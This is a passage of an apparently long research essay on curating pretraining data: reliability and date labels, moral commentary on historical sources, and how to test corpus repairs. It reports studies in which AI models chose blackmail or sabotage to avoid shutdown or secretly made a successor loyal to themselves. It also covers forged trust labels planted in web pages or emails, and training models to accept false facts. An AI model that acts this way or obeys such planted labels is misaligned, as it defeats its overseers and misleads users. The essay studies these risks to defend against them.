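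Finer labels seem to speed up learning more than coarse ones. In *Beyond URLs* (2025), Fan, Hashemi and colleagues labelled pages with a classifier's score for educational value. Scores rounded to three levels made no difference to a model with 1.5 billion parameters. With scores at least ten times finer, the model needed only 60 billion tokens to reach the performance that normally took 100 billion, about the same gain as with full web addresses. Coarse scoring probably explains why *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found no benefit from quality scores. A simple "high" or "low" may still be enough to steer a model, since Korbak and colleagues used only two markers.

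In *MAPLE*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) come closer to testing factual accuracy. They trained models from scratch on news articles labelled with a web address, country and continent, then asked questions whose answers depend on the country, such as which agency publishes the census. They mainly measured how often a model preferred the right answer for both of two countries when only the country label changed.

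Models with three billion parameters switched correctly for only 24.1% of the pairs when trained with labels, and for 21.4% when trained without labels but given the same country label with the question. With one billion parameters, the figures were 7.8% and 6.0%. Training with labels therefore helped a little, but most of the ability came from stating the country with the question.

### Dates

A fact can depend on time in the same way. An editor who updated the number of known exoplanets in a 2012 article would turn a true statement about 2012 into a false one, and the new number would soon be out of date too. The article needs a timestamp, so the model can learn that the number was right in 2012 and that later articles give higher ones. A timestamp can't correct a claim that was never true, such as the Halvern pamphlet's 1887.

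A model trained on undated text mixes facts from different years. *Temporal Alignment of Time Sensitive Facts with Activation Engineering* (2025) calls the result a "chaotic sense of time". The year a model treats as the present can also differ from the period its knowledge reflects. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) uses the verb tenses a model prefers to infer which year it treats as the present. For OLMo-7B, that year was 2022, but the model was best at predicting text from early 2020. Its training data ended in early 2023.

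In *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (2021), Dhingra and colleagues trained models on text joined to timestamps. In *TiMoE* (2025), Faro, Fan and colleagues instead divided the corpus by date and trained six small models, called experts, each on text from a different two-year period between 2013 and 2024. If a question comes with a date, the system switches off every expert whose period ends after that date and combines the predictions of the rest.

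To test this, they wrote 10,000 questions with answer options marked as past, future or irrelevant. The system cut errors based on future knowledge by up to 15%, and its best version did at least as well as the best single expert on eight standard language tests.

This design prevents an answer about 2016 from using an article written in 2020, if the dates are right. It is less suited to removing outdated answers, because the older experts still contribute to every prediction. It also excludes some usable text. The 2017–2018 expert is unavailable for a question dated June 2018, although much of that expert's text was already public. *DatedGPT* (2026) is simpler and uses a separate model for each yearly cutoff.

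Wrong timestamps undermine all these methods. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) notes that scanned print with an incorrect date can give a model information from after its supposed cutoff. Web pages cause a similar problem when the only date available is the day a crawler fetched them. If a 2012 article giving the number of known exoplanets was copied to another site and crawled in 2024, its count would appear to be the 2024 figure.

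### One label per document or per claim

Whole documents are the easiest to label, since most web corpora already store each page's address. But if 10% of the claims on "low reliability" pages are false, the label also applies to the 90% that are true. Korbak and colleagues found that labelling each sentence worked much better than labelling each document. In the Halvern pamphlet, an editor could put "date disputed" before the first sentence and leave the sentence about the four children unlabelled.

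Labels for single claims have to come from a checker, which will make mistakes. In the earlier example of a million claims, 3.3% of them false, deleting every flagged claim would remove 48,350 true ones. Labelling the flagged claims instead would keep them all in the corpus. Only 6,600 of the 925,250 unflagged claims, or 0.7%, are false, so a model that perfectly learned the difference between flagged and unflagged claims could reduce its error rate from 3.3% to 0.7% when asked for unflagged text.

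Real models won't learn the difference perfectly, and they can rely too much on a label. In Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiment, labels that were right only half the time had no effect on what the model learned. When the labels were right 95% of the time, the model relied more on the label than on whether a definition agreed with the other data. A false claim with a trusted label could then do more harm than the same claim without one.

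### Prestige and reliability

A reliability label often reflects reputation, because reputation is easier to look up than accuracy. In the Halvern example, a national newspaper that copied the pamphlet's wrong year would get a better label than the parish burial register that has the right one. Checking a random sample of each source's claims would give a fairer rating.

Even a fair average rating can mislead, because a source may be reliable on one subject and poor on another. NASA, for example, is an authority on the Moon landings but not on influenza. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) cites earlier work that treats this as a core limitation of giving each source one rating. An editor could rate each source separately on each subject, but each rating would then need its own sample.

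### When the label is missing

Most users won't type a reliability label before a question. If every document a model was trained on had a label, a question without one will be unlike its training data. Gao and colleagues found that a model trained only on labelled pages averaged 50.3% when tested without labels, compared with 55.7% after ordinary training. Leaving the labels out for the last 10% of training fixed this. Fan and colleagues instead drop 10% of the labels at random throughout training.

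*When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) reports another drawback from experiments with artificial languages. Training with labels improved results on long prompts but not on short ones, probably because only long prompts contain enough clues for the model to work out the missing label. Developers can avoid the problem by adding the label to every prompt, out of the user's sight.

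### Asking for the unreliable kind

A model that can produce reliable text on request can also produce unreliable text. Someone who controls the whole prompt can replace "Reliability: high" with "Reliability: low", as Gao and colleagues in effect did with the 4chan address. Hiding the label is only a partial defence. Korbak and colleagues had another model search for prompts that produced bad text, and its success was still rising after ten rounds, although their labelled models resisted much better than ordinary ones.

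False text can also carry a trusted label. In *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, Jia and Wu (2026) fine-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions in which "(Reward: 5)" always appeared beside the correct option. When they moved the label to a wrong option, the models chose that option 97% to 100% of the time. The made-up word "Florp" worked as well as "Reward". Without any label, the models still got 72% to 78% of the questions right on average, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the problem.

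Telling two of the models to ignore the label had almost no effect, and they still followed it on 97% and 100% of the questions. The labels in a pretraining corpus would be less consistent than these, and Jia and Wu found that models followed a less reliable label less often. But a web page or email in a prompt could contain a forged "Reliability: high", so a developer should strip such labels from outside text and test whether the model accepts a false statement that carries the label.

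Someone can also train this obedience deliberately. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* describes fine-tuning a model on documents that are each preceded by a fact stated inside a special marker. The model then tends to accept a new false fact placed inside the same marker, even without training on documents about that fact.

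## Adding moral context to factual material

The slave ship's ledger would deserve the label "Reliability: high" because it records prices and deaths accurately, but the label wouldn't indicate that the trade was wrong. Some researchers therefore propose adding moral context to the training corpus by pairing accounts of atrocities, fraud and prejudice with explanations of why these were wrong, so that a model learns both the facts and how to judge them.

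### The argument and its rival

The proposal depends on four premises. The first is that models learn from text both what happened and how people judge it. The second is that many documents record a wrong without judging it, or even praise it. The third is that a model connects a judgement with the facts more firmly if the two appear together in pretraining than if it learns the judgement later. The fourth is that the added text doesn't distort or displace the facts.

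Models learn moral judgements from text and apply them to similar cases, so the many documents that contain no judgement don't all need one added. A model may well work out that locking children out in the snow was cruel, because many other documents condemn similar acts, but it can't work out that the Halvern strike ended in 1878 if it has never trained on the burial register. Moral context should help most with wrongs that few documents condemn, such as an investment fraud that appears online mainly in the fraudsters' own brochures.

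The main dispute is about when a model should learn values. On the rival view, a pretraining corpus should be an accurate record of what people did and wrote, including what they wrongly approved of, and developers should teach values afterwards through fine-tuning and preference ratings. They can then state the values in one place, test them, and revise them without pretraining again, whereas revising a moral judgment spread over millions of documents would mean changing the documents and training a new model. Different products can also share one pretrained model. A children's tutor might comment on the cruelty of the Halvern lockout, while a tool for historians might give only the facts unless someone asks for a judgment.

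Supporters of moral context reply that later training is shallow. It can teach a model to refuse harmful requests, but further training on an unrelated subject can undo much of the effect. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) tests this argument most directly.

### The five parts of Safety Pretraining

They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on educational web pages, programming questions, mathematics and synthetic text, and changed the web pages in several ways.

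The team first gave pages a safety score from 0 to 5, where a higher score means more harmful text. A page that scores 0 suits any audience. A score of 3 covers stereotypes and moderate violence, and 5 covers threats, hate speech and instructions for illegal acts. GPT-4o-mini scored a sample of pages. A seven-billion-parameter language model and a small classifier each scored the rest, and the team used the higher score for each page. Using the higher score catches more harmful pages but also flags more harmless ones.

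The team used recontextualisation for pages that scored 1 to 3. The eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 rewrote each page in a randomly chosen format, such as a podcast, a textbook chapter or a conversation between a parent and child. The team prompted the model to write for middle-school pupils, keep all the core ideas, explain why any sensitive idea was sensitive, and make every sentence safe to read on its own. This produced about 100 billion tokens of new text.

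The team turned pages that scored 4 or 5 into refusal dialogues. In each one, a user makes a request based on the harmful page, and an assistant politely declines, explains what is wrong with the request, and sometimes suggests an alternative. The team then had Llama turn these dialogues into moral education texts, which are articles about the principle behind each refusal, written in the style of an educational website.

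The last part is a harmfulness tag, a marker inserted at random positions in harmful text. The number of markers inserted equals 5% of the text's length. The model learns to predict the marker near harmful content. When the trained model generates text, a program keeps several possible continuations and, at each step, discards the half most likely to lead to the marker. The tag is therefore used to detect harmful text, unlike the labels in conditional training, which are used to prompt the model for one kind of text.

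### What each part added

After pretraining, the team fine-tuned every model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and all the models then rarely complied with such requests. The team next trained them on GSM8K, a set of harmless school mathematics problems, and measured how often they complied with harmful requests. Another model judged whether each answer carried out the request.

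| Pretraining text | Harmful requests fulfilled |
|---|---|
| All the web text, unchanged | 38.8% |
| Only pages that scored 0 | 43.8% |
| Those pages, plus rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral education texts | 20.0% |
| The same, plus harmfulness tags | About 8% |

The large fall from 38.8% to about 8% supports the claim that later training alone is fragile. When the team left the tags out of pretraining and used them only in fine-tuning, the model still complied with about 30% of requests. Before fine-tuning, the model with all the changes to its pretraining data completed 11% of harmful prompts, compared with 44% for the standard model.

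The individual steps are weaker evidence for moral context. Maini and colleagues say moral education brought the largest gain, but adding it lowered compliance by 5.1 percentage points, less than the refusal dialogues (8.5) or the rewritten pages (10.2). The refusal dialogues train a model in almost exactly the behaviour the test measures. The moral education texts come from those dialogues, so they concern the same kinds of request, such as help with fraud or hacking. A gain from either doesn't show that a model has learned to judge a massacre or a slave ledger. The last step also changes how the model generates text, not only what it trained on.

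The rewritten pages are closest to the original proposal, but the experiment doesn't isolate what made them useful. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model trained only on the safest pages did badly because it never encountered harmful patterns and so couldn't learn to respond to them. But that set of pages was also smaller and less varied. A page with a passing mention of political or religious beliefs scores at least 2, so keeping only pages that score 0 removes a lot of ordinary writing about society. The rewritten pages brought back those subjects in a wide range of formats. To test the moral context itself, researchers would need a control with the same pages in the same formats but without the moral explanations.

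Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, used the same data but varied when the added text first appeared. Models pretrained only on safe pages were again the least safe. With ordinary text generation, models that started training on the added text after 20% or 60% of pretraining were safer than models trained on it from the start, so more moral context isn't always better. Starting later also means training on less of the added text, so the effects of timing and amount are hard to separate. Three of the researchers had also led the original project, so this is not an independent replication.

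Both experiments used a single size of small model and mainly measured compliance with harmful requests. A model can refuse such requests and still make factual errors, such as giving the wrong year for a famous fraud.

The evidence on how adding moral context affects factual knowledge is mixed. On TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test, Maini and colleagues' model scored 35.2% after training on unchanged web text, 34.6% after training on only the safest pages, and 33.0% when the rewritten pages were added. Rewriting is meant to save facts that filtering would lose, so adding the rewritten pages should have raised the score. Sam and colleagues found the opposite, with 12.7% for a model that had the added text throughout pretraining and 6.0% for one trained only on safe pages. But a model that got the added text only after 60% of pretraining scored 5.8%. Most trivia questions have little to do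 with harmful material, so a better test would use questions about facts from the pages that Llama had rewritten.

### The Duluth postcard

One of Maini and colleagues' examples shows how a rewrite can lose facts. On 15 June 1920, a mob in Duluth, Minnesota, took three Black circus workers, Elias Clayton, Elmer Jackson and Isaac McGhie, from the city jail and lynched them. Photographs of the lynching became postcards. The original web page is a caption to one of these, and the rewrite is a conversation in which a child asks a parent about the picture.

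| In the caption | In the printed part of the rewrite |
|---|---|
| A postcard of a lynching | Kept |
| Duluth, Minnesota | "our country" |
| 1920 | "a long time ago" |
| Three victims | "some people" |
| Two are hanging and the third is on the ground | They are "hanging from trees" |
| The victims were Black | Not stated, though the parent mentions racism |
| Such postcards were popular souvenirs | Missing |

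Only one of the seven details survives intact, though the paper prints just the beginning of the conversation and later lines may include some of the others. The printed part also wrongly adds trees, which the caption doesn't mention. The mob hanged the men from a light pole. Llama probably added trees because so many other accounts of lynchings mention them.

Of the details the new version leaves out, the souvenirs matter most for moral understanding. People bought and kept pictures of a murder, which shows how openly their society accepted it. A reader who learns only that "some people" did "very hurtful things" would not discover this. When the child asks why, the parent calls it "a very complex issue" before mentioning racism. The new version disapproves of the lynching but gives a model less information about what was wrong with it than the caption did.

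The instructions probably caused much of this. It is easier to make "some people did hurtful things" safe for a twelve-year-old to read alone than "Two of the Black victims are still hanging." Maini and colleagues compare their method to the way children learn about painful subjects in class, but a teacher leaves out details partly to spare pupils distress, and a training corpus needs those details. The researchers knew that omission was a danger, and they revised their prompts several times because early versions produced text that skipped important points.

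### Checking a rewrite

A rewrite should keep the source's names, dates, places and numbers, and its account of who did what to whom. It should also show the source's attitudes, such as the pride in the Halvern pamphlet, without endorsing them. A check for these could have four parts.

A simple program can start, without a language model, by listing the names and numbers in the source and searching for each in the new version. For the postcard, it would have reported that "Duluth", "Minnesota" and "1920" were missing.

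Next, one model can write questions from the source, such as "How many people died?" and "What did people do with the postcards?", and another can try to answer them using only the rewrite. The share of correct answers measures how much information the rewrite kept. Unlike a search for exact words, this test doesn't count a change in wording as lost information.

The same method works in reverse to find additions. A model writes questions from the rewrite and looks for the answers in the source. If the source doesn't contain an answer, as with the trees, the program has to find outside evidence for the new detail or remove it.

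Finally, a reviewer should check whether the moral explanation identifies the wrong, who committed it and who suffered it, and whether it gives a reason. "Lynchings were a very painful part of our history" contains no false claim, but it omits the killers, while "A mob murdered three men" includes them. Human reviewers should check a sample of rewrites for this, because a model that softens language when writing may also miss softened language when checking.

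If a rewrite fails, the editor can keep the original page and add the judgement separately.

### Training on stories about AI

Later research has tested how added moral material affects a model's own conduct. The web contains a lot of writing about artificial intelligence, much of it about machines that deceive or attack people. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) investigated whether training on such writing makes models behave worse.

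The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each. One learned from ordinary text. For another, they used a word list to remove most discussion of AI and repeated other pages to keep the corpus the same size. Two more learned from the ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, including news articles, research papers and science fiction. AI systems facing difficult choices acted well in one set of these documents and badly in the other, and both sets explained why the AI had rejected the alternative.

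The researchers then described situations to the models and asked them to choose between two actions. In one situation, an AI is designing its successor and can either follow its developers' goals or secretly make the successor loyal to its own. The table gives the share of bad choices, first for questions with matching synthetic documents and then for questions without them.

| Training text | Matching documents | No matching documents |
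|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

The good examples worked even though the corpus still contained all the alarming text, and they worked on questions they hadn't covered. After further training in helpfulness and safety, and with a prompt asking for good behaviour, the model trained on good examples made bad choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model.

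These results support the idea that adding good text can do more than removing bad text. But they conflict with the claim that filtering makes models less safe, because removing discussion of AI reduced bad choices by 14 points. The conflict may arise because Tice and colleagues kept the corpus the same size, or because the tests measure different things. A model has to recognise a harmful request to refuse it, but it may stop expecting an AI to misbehave simply because it hasn't seen bad examples.

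The timing results weaken the case for leaving values until fine-tuning, but they don't refute it. The model made bad choices 15.2% of the time when the researchers added good examples only in the last 1% of pretraining, using a tenth as many synthetic tokens, and 13.2% of the time when they added them throughout. A developer can therefore add this kind of text to an existing model's training and revise it with fairly little compute, which removes one of the main advantages of waiting until fine-tuning.

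The average score on seven standard tests of general ability fell by two to four points. Scores on PopQA hardly changed, but the models that had the new documents only late in training scored 47% on MMLU, down from 53%. Each model also comes from a single training run, and choosing between two written options is much easier than behaving well over a long task. Most importantly, the added documents were about what an AI should do and didn't explain what was wrong with historical events, so the results support the general method more than its use on sources like the Duluth caption.

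### Giving reasons in later training

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) offer evidence for both views in *Teaching Claude Why*. They worked on Claude, Anthropic's language model, which had sometimes chosen blackmail or sabotage in fictional tests, for example to avoid being shut down.

Researchers first fine-tuned an older Claude model on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in similar situations. This reduced its rate of bad actions only from 22% to 15%. When they used responses that also discussed the ethical reasons for acting well, the rate fell to about 3%. The difference remained when the sets of examples were the same size.

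They then tried training on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives careful advice. These were much less like the test, because the model itself had no chance to misbehave. Yet three million tokens of advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of examples that resembled the test. The model trained on advice also did better in a broader audit of its behaviour, whereas training on test-like examples had mostly improved the test score.

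A small, carefully written dataset had a large effect, which is good news for anyone who wants to teach values after pretraining. But the result also supports a central part of the case for moral context, that explanations carry over to new situations better than bare examples do. A corpus that only labelled the Halvern lockout "wrong" would resemble the bare examples.

Before the conversational stage, Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on ordinary documents, including discussions of Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why, and stories about AIs behaving admirably. Together these documents cut the rate of blackmail in one test from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from scores. Models also remembered the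 constitution's content better when they learned it from documents than from conversations. The researchers suggest that this is because models acquire most of their knowledge from documents.

Using both stages was therefore the most effective approach, although neither view in its pure form recommends it, and even this may not be effective enough. Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote on behalf of an Anthropic research team that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is evidence against relying on fine-tuning alone, but it should also concern supporters of moral context. A model could learn to condemn lynching in a history lesson and still help someone write a threatening letter, and no experiment has yet shown that attaching moral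 judgements to historical sources would prevent this.

### Objections to moral context

An obvious objection is that somebody has to decide what is right. Safety Pretraining left most of these decisions to a small language model and a set of prompts from one research team. A passing mention of religion can score 2, so a page about a village's church festival could go to the rewriting model along with a page of insults, and return with a warning added about why its subject is sensitive. Tice and colleagues call the choice of which values to instil an important open problem and don't try to solve it.

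Supporters can reply, as defenders of Musk's plan do, that every corpus and all later training already reflect someone's choices. Leaving the pamphlet's praise for the lockout unanswered is one such choice. This refutes the idea that an untouched corpus would be neutral, but it doesn't entitle a developer to add any judgement it likes. The reply is strongest for cases such as the Duluth lynching, where people of very different politics and religions agree. Publishing the prompts and the added text, as Maini and colleagues did, at least lets outsiders see which judgements a developer has chosen.

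Moral context is harder to add when the question is disputed. Suppose an editor asks a model to comment on every strike in a corpus. If the model tends to favor strikers, its comments may repeat that view across thousands of documents with different formats and details. A model trained on those documents would learn that people agree about strikes when they don't. A fact-checker wouldn't catch this moral version of a coherent error.

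For these questions, an editor can describe the disagreement without giving a verdict. A note on the Halvern strike could explain what the strikers wanted, why the owners refused, and how people have since argued about it. The note could still say that shutting the children out was cruel, because that judgement doesn't depend on who was right about wages. To separate contested judgements from widely shared ones, an editor could show each proposed judgement to people with opposing political views and add it only if nearly all of them accept it.

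That test can fail because people can agree on something wrong. A panel of white Americans in 1900 might have approved some of the prejudices that the added text is meant to correct. A note should therefore give its reasons as well as its conclusion, so that later editors can find any bad reasoning. An editor who is anxious to be fair may make the opposite mistake and present a settled question as open, and the parent's remark about "a very complex issue" comes close to this.

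Another worry is that moralising will replace information, because sentences that tell readers how to feel take up space that facts could have used. The Duluth conversation is a clear example. A model trained on enough moralising text might lecture people who ask simple questions. Maini and colleagues tested for a related problem by giving their models 300 harmless requests that sounded harmful, and found no sign that their method made the models less helpful. That is reassuring about refusals, but a model can answer a question and still add an unwanted sermon. Short notes with specific reasons, such as "The mob killed three men who had not been tried", should reduce the risk because they state facts that also supply most of the moral argument.

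Historians may object that such notes are anachronistic because they judge the past by standards that people at the time didn't have. A doctor who bled a feverish patient in 1790 probably did harm, but was following the best advice available, and a note calling the treatment cruel would misrepresent the doctor. The objection is right about honest mistakes but much weaker where people at the time knew better. The United States banned lynching postcards from the mail in 1908, and Minnesota passed a law against lynching in April 1921, less than a year after the murders in Duluth. An editor can include such facts to show that the condemnation isn't only modern. Where it is modern, the editor can date the note and explain what people believed earlier.

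### A rewrite or a separate commentary

Many of these objections are stronger against a rewrite than against a commentary placed beside an unchanged source. For the Duluth caption, a commentary might read:

> The three men were Elias Clayton, Elmer Jackson and Isaac McGhie. A mob took them from jail after a report that a young woman had been raped, which a doctor's evidence later discredited. None of them had been tried. Three members of the mob went to prison for rioting, but no one was prosecuted for the murders. The killings were wrong whether or not the accusation was true, and selling pictures of them as souvenirs turned the victims' deaths into entertainment.

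The caption still gives the place, year and number of victims, and the commentary adds facts the caption never contained. A mistake in the commentary doesn't alter the source. A reviewer has to check only the new paragraph, and an editor who later changes a judgement can replace that paragraph without changing anything else. The model also learns how people once described a lynching, which it needs to recognise similar language elsewhere.

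The disadvantage is that the model still trains on the source. This does little harm with a caption, but a racist pamphlet might contain pages of fluent abuse, and a paragraph of criticism at the end wouldn't stop a model from learning to write more of it. Detailed instructions for a crime would remain just as usable. A rewrite can leave out the abuse or the instructions and keep the history. Curators should still keep the source outside the training corpus, so that people can check the rewrite against it.

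The position of the commentary also affects what the model learns. If the commentary follows the source, the model learns to produce a judgement in response to the facts, which is the purpose of the proposal. Commentary placed first works more like a label, and the model learns what kind of source follows a warning. The source and commentary must also fit into the same training window, so in a long document an editor may need to put a short commentary after each passage that requires one.

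An editor could use Rathi and Radford's loss masking as a compromise for abusive sources, masking the abuse but not the commentary on it. The model could then learn to criticise the abuse without learning to produce it. The editor should mask only the abusive words, because masking the whole source would also stop the model from learning the facts in it.

None of these published experiments compares the two methods on the same sources. The nearest evidence for commentary is from Tice and colleagues, who got better results by adding good examples to an unchanged corpus than by removing bad ones. But the documents they added were self-contained, not comments on particular pages. Maini and colleagues left harmful text in place and tagged it as harmful, but the tags didn't explain what was wrong with it. Even without a direct comparison, commentary is the safer choice for the Duluth caption because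 the model will still have the city, the year and the three victims, whatever it learns from the added judgement.

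## Testing whether a repair worked

To find out whether corrections to the training text make a model more accurate, an editor has to train separate models on the old text and the repaired text and compare them. Asking the models directly about each repaired fact is not enough, because a model can answer correctly and still make bad decisions about the same subject.

### Training the models to compare

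Suppose an editor has corrected 200 pages that gave 1913 instead of 1931 as the year a bridge opened. The editor trains several small models on the old corpus and several on the repaired one, all with the same size, settings and number of tokens. If a repair removes pages, the editor has to replace them with other text, as Tice and colleagues did in their experiment, so that the models trained on the repaired corpus don't also get less training.

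Small models usually train on only a sample of the corpus. A random 1% would contain about two of the 200 pages, probably too few to teach a model either year. The sample should therefore include every page about the bridge, true or false. The bridge then makes up a larger share of the training text than in the full corpus, which could distort the result. The design of *Hubble* (2025) offers a way to check for this. Its main experiment compares standard models with models trained on text with extra passages inserted, at two model sizes and with both 100 billion and 500 billion tokens.

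The models trained on each corpus should differ in their seed, the number that sets a model's random starting values and the order of its documents. Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, trained 1,050 models on 25 corpora, with three seeds for each combination of corpus and size. Among models with one billion parameters, changing only the seed produced a standard deviation of up to 2 percentage points on most tests. If *n* models train on each corpus, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is then

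2 × √(2/*n*)

With three models on each corpus, the uncertainty is 1.6 points, so a one-point gain could easily be luck. Reducing the uncertainty to half a point would take 32 models on each corpus.

Small models are still a useful guide. In about 80% of comparisons, the corpus that gave better results in a model with 150 million parameters also did so in one with a billion. But very small models answer many questions no better than chance, as *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) points out. Measuring the probability a model gives to the right answer helps, because that probability can rise long before the model starts choosing the answer.

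The training settings can also change which corpus produces the better model. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, compared a web corpus with a version that had stricter removal of duplicates. The original gave better results at one learning rate, the setting that controls how far each training step moves the parameters, but the stricter version gave better results at a slightly higher one. They recommend training the small models at a very low learning rate, which raised the correlation between the small models' rankings of 23 datasets and those of well-tuned larger models above 0.95. However, they ranked the datasets by how well models predicted general text. A small model trained at such a low rate probably learns few individual facts, so an editor testing a factual repair would do better to try two or three ordinary learning rates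 and check whether the result holds.

### Questions about the repair

The questions should approach the repaired fact from several directions and also cover facts that the editor didn't touch.

| Question | Right answer | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| When did the bridge open? | 1931 | The repaired fact |
| Did the bridge open in 1913? | No | The same fact when the question suggests the old error |
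| Could a soldier on leave in 1917 have crossed the bridge? | No | A consequence of the fact |
| Write a short history of the town for visitors. | Any opening date given is 1931 | Use of the fact in a task |
| When did the town's railway station open? | The same as before the repair | Damage to other facts |

The list should include tasks because models often fail to correct a false claim while doing something else. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) tested eight models on false claims presented first alone and then inside routine requests. The models failed to correct the claims in 19.3% to 89.6% of the routine cases, and even models that corrected isolated claims at a high rate had this problem.

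The wording of the question and the scoring rule can also change a test's result. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu trained a Llama model on false capitals for 12 countries, then asked it to name each capital. They counted one false answer when their scoring program accepted only a bare city name, and six in the same responses when they also accepted full sentences. When they asked for a sentence instead of a city, the model gave 11 false answers. For ten of the 17 false answers from the two prompts, the model had given the true capital a higher probability than the false one. An editor should therefore read what the models write as well as compare probabilities.

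Testing the models at several stages of training is also worthwhile. Churina and colleagues found that a model could steadily prefer the true answer for a long time and then abruptly switch to the false one, so a single early test may be misleading.

### Matched controls and broad benchmarks

A matched control is a model trained the same way except for the one feature under test. It matters most when a developer trains an existing model further, because that training can damage the model even if every added sentence is true.

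Tian and Rizoiu trained one copy of Qwen3.5-9B on statements that Beijing is the capital of Spain, and another on matching true statements about Madrid. The original model scored 77.4% on MMLU, the copy trained on false statements scored 73.0%, and the copy trained on true statements scored 73.3%. The false content therefore accounted for only about 0.3 points of the first copy's 4.4-point loss.

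The comparison was repeated with two more seeds. One gave nearly the same difference, but in the other the model trained on false statements scored 10.4 points higher than its control, which had an unusually low score of 61.1%. Someone who ran only that pair might conclude that training on false statements, such as that Spain's capital is Beijing, improves a model.

A broad benchmark can also miss a large change in particular facts. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents that wrongly placed the spleen on the right side of the body. The model then preferred the false answer on all 12 questions about the spleen's position, but scored only 0.2 points below its control on MMLU. Only six of MMLU's 14,042 questions mention the spleen. Two of those ask where it is, and the model answered both correctly.

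The same problem that hid the damage in the medical misinformation study by Alber and colleagues can also hide a successful repair. If five MMLU questions concern repaired facts, a model that goes from getting all five wrong to getting all five right raises its score by less than 0.04 percentage points. An editor should still run a broad benchmark to detect general damage, but also needs separate questions about the repaired facts, with checked answer keys.

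### A game about capital cities

To test whether a model's direct answer predicts a decision, Tian and Rizoiu designed a guessing game. The board has eight city cards: a country's real capital, the false capital from the training text, and six others. A simple program tries to pick the capital by asking the model seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France is one of four named cities. The model answers from memory and is never shown the whole board.

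Each card has its own pattern of seven yes-or-no answers. Paris might have YNYNYNY and Berlin NYYNNYY. The program picks the card whose pattern is closest to the model's answers. Any two patterns differ in four places, so one wrong answer can't change the choice. The program always follows the same rule, so if two models get different results on the same board, they must have answered differently.

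The researchers trained eight models on 1,000 false statements per country and trained matched controls on true ones. When asked to choose directly between the two capitals, the models trained on false statements preferred the false capital 95.8% to 100% of the time. Yet the program chose the false capital as its final answer in only 2.7% to 21.3% of games. The false training also caused other mistakes. Gemma-2-9B's accuracy in the game was 88.1% with true training and 61.7% with false training, but the false capital's share rose by only about ten points. The program can end up at a third city when some of the model's answers fit the true capital and others fit the false one.

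A model could also answer a direct question correctly and still make a bad decision. With 500 false statements per country, the smallest model still preferred the true capital for 15 of 33 countries across three runs. Those countries accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which the choice changed from the true capital to the false one. The model's preference for the true capital had almost disappeared for these countries, but a test that recorded only right or wrong answers would have counted them as correct.

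The effect was also smaller in larger models. False training raised the share of false choices by 14.4 percentage points in a model with 500 million parameters, but by 4.0 and 3.1 points in related models with 1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters. An editor who has tested a repair on small models should therefore repeat the comparison on a larger one before relying on the size of the effect.

### When correction restores only the answer

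The researchers then tried to repair models trained on false capitals. In the main experiment, false statements had replaced all the true ones about the chosen countries. Corrective training on the true statements appeared to work, since the models then preferred the right capital in 96.4% to 100% of direct comparisons.

In the game, however, the corrected models were right only 10.8% of the time, less than the 12.5% expected from picking a card at random. Clean models given the same corrective training were right 88.4% of the time.

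After the correction, the models had almost stopped giving useful answers to the yes-or-no questions. They answered "true" to 50.1% of those where that was correct and 49.0% of those where it wasn't. A return of the old falsehoods does not fully explain this, because only 25 of 825 games ended with the false capital. The models also did badly on questions that put the true and false capitals in the same group, where the answer is the same whichever capital a model believes is correct. Before the correction, the same models had been right in 81.1% to 93.5% of games, so the corrective training had triggered the collapse.

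To check that this wasn't just an effect of more training, the researchers gave other copies the same amount of training on text that left out the chosen countries. They then compared four accuracies:

effect = (*P*₁ − *P*₂) − (*C*₁ − *C*₂)

*P* is the accuracy of models first trained on false statements, and *C* is the accuracy of clean models. Subscript 1 means the models then received corrective training, and subscript 2 means they trained on the other text. The effect was −67.3, −27.3 and −72.4 points in the three runs. Corrective training harmed the models first trained on false statements far more than the clean ones, though the experiment doesn't explain why.

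The result was much milder when the false statements had appeared beside true ones. This is closer to a real corpus, where true and false pages about a subject usually appear together. Correction brought the direct preference for the right capital to 98.8%, and accuracy in the game went from 88.8% to 82.7%. The corrected models did better than clean ones in some runs and worse in others. Some traces of the falsehood remained. When a prompt told the corrected models to use the false capital, they did so in 125 of 165 games, compared with 72 for clean models.

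The severe result comes from one model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and three runs, each with a different set of 11 countries. The researchers had planned to test nine combinations of model and type of fact, but in six the models couldn't play the game well enough to begin with. Corrected Llama models lost much of their ability in the game even when they had never trained on false capitals, so their results provide little evidence about misinformation. The false statements also formed a cycle in which each country's false capital was another country's real one, which may have made them unusually hard to separate.

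The models in this experiment had also already learned the false capitals, whereas a model trained from scratch on a repaired corpus would never have learned them. The experiment is therefore a good reason to distrust direct questions as a test and to be careful when repairing finished models, but it isn't evidence against correcting a corpus before training.

### Leaving, replacing or correcting the bushfire posts

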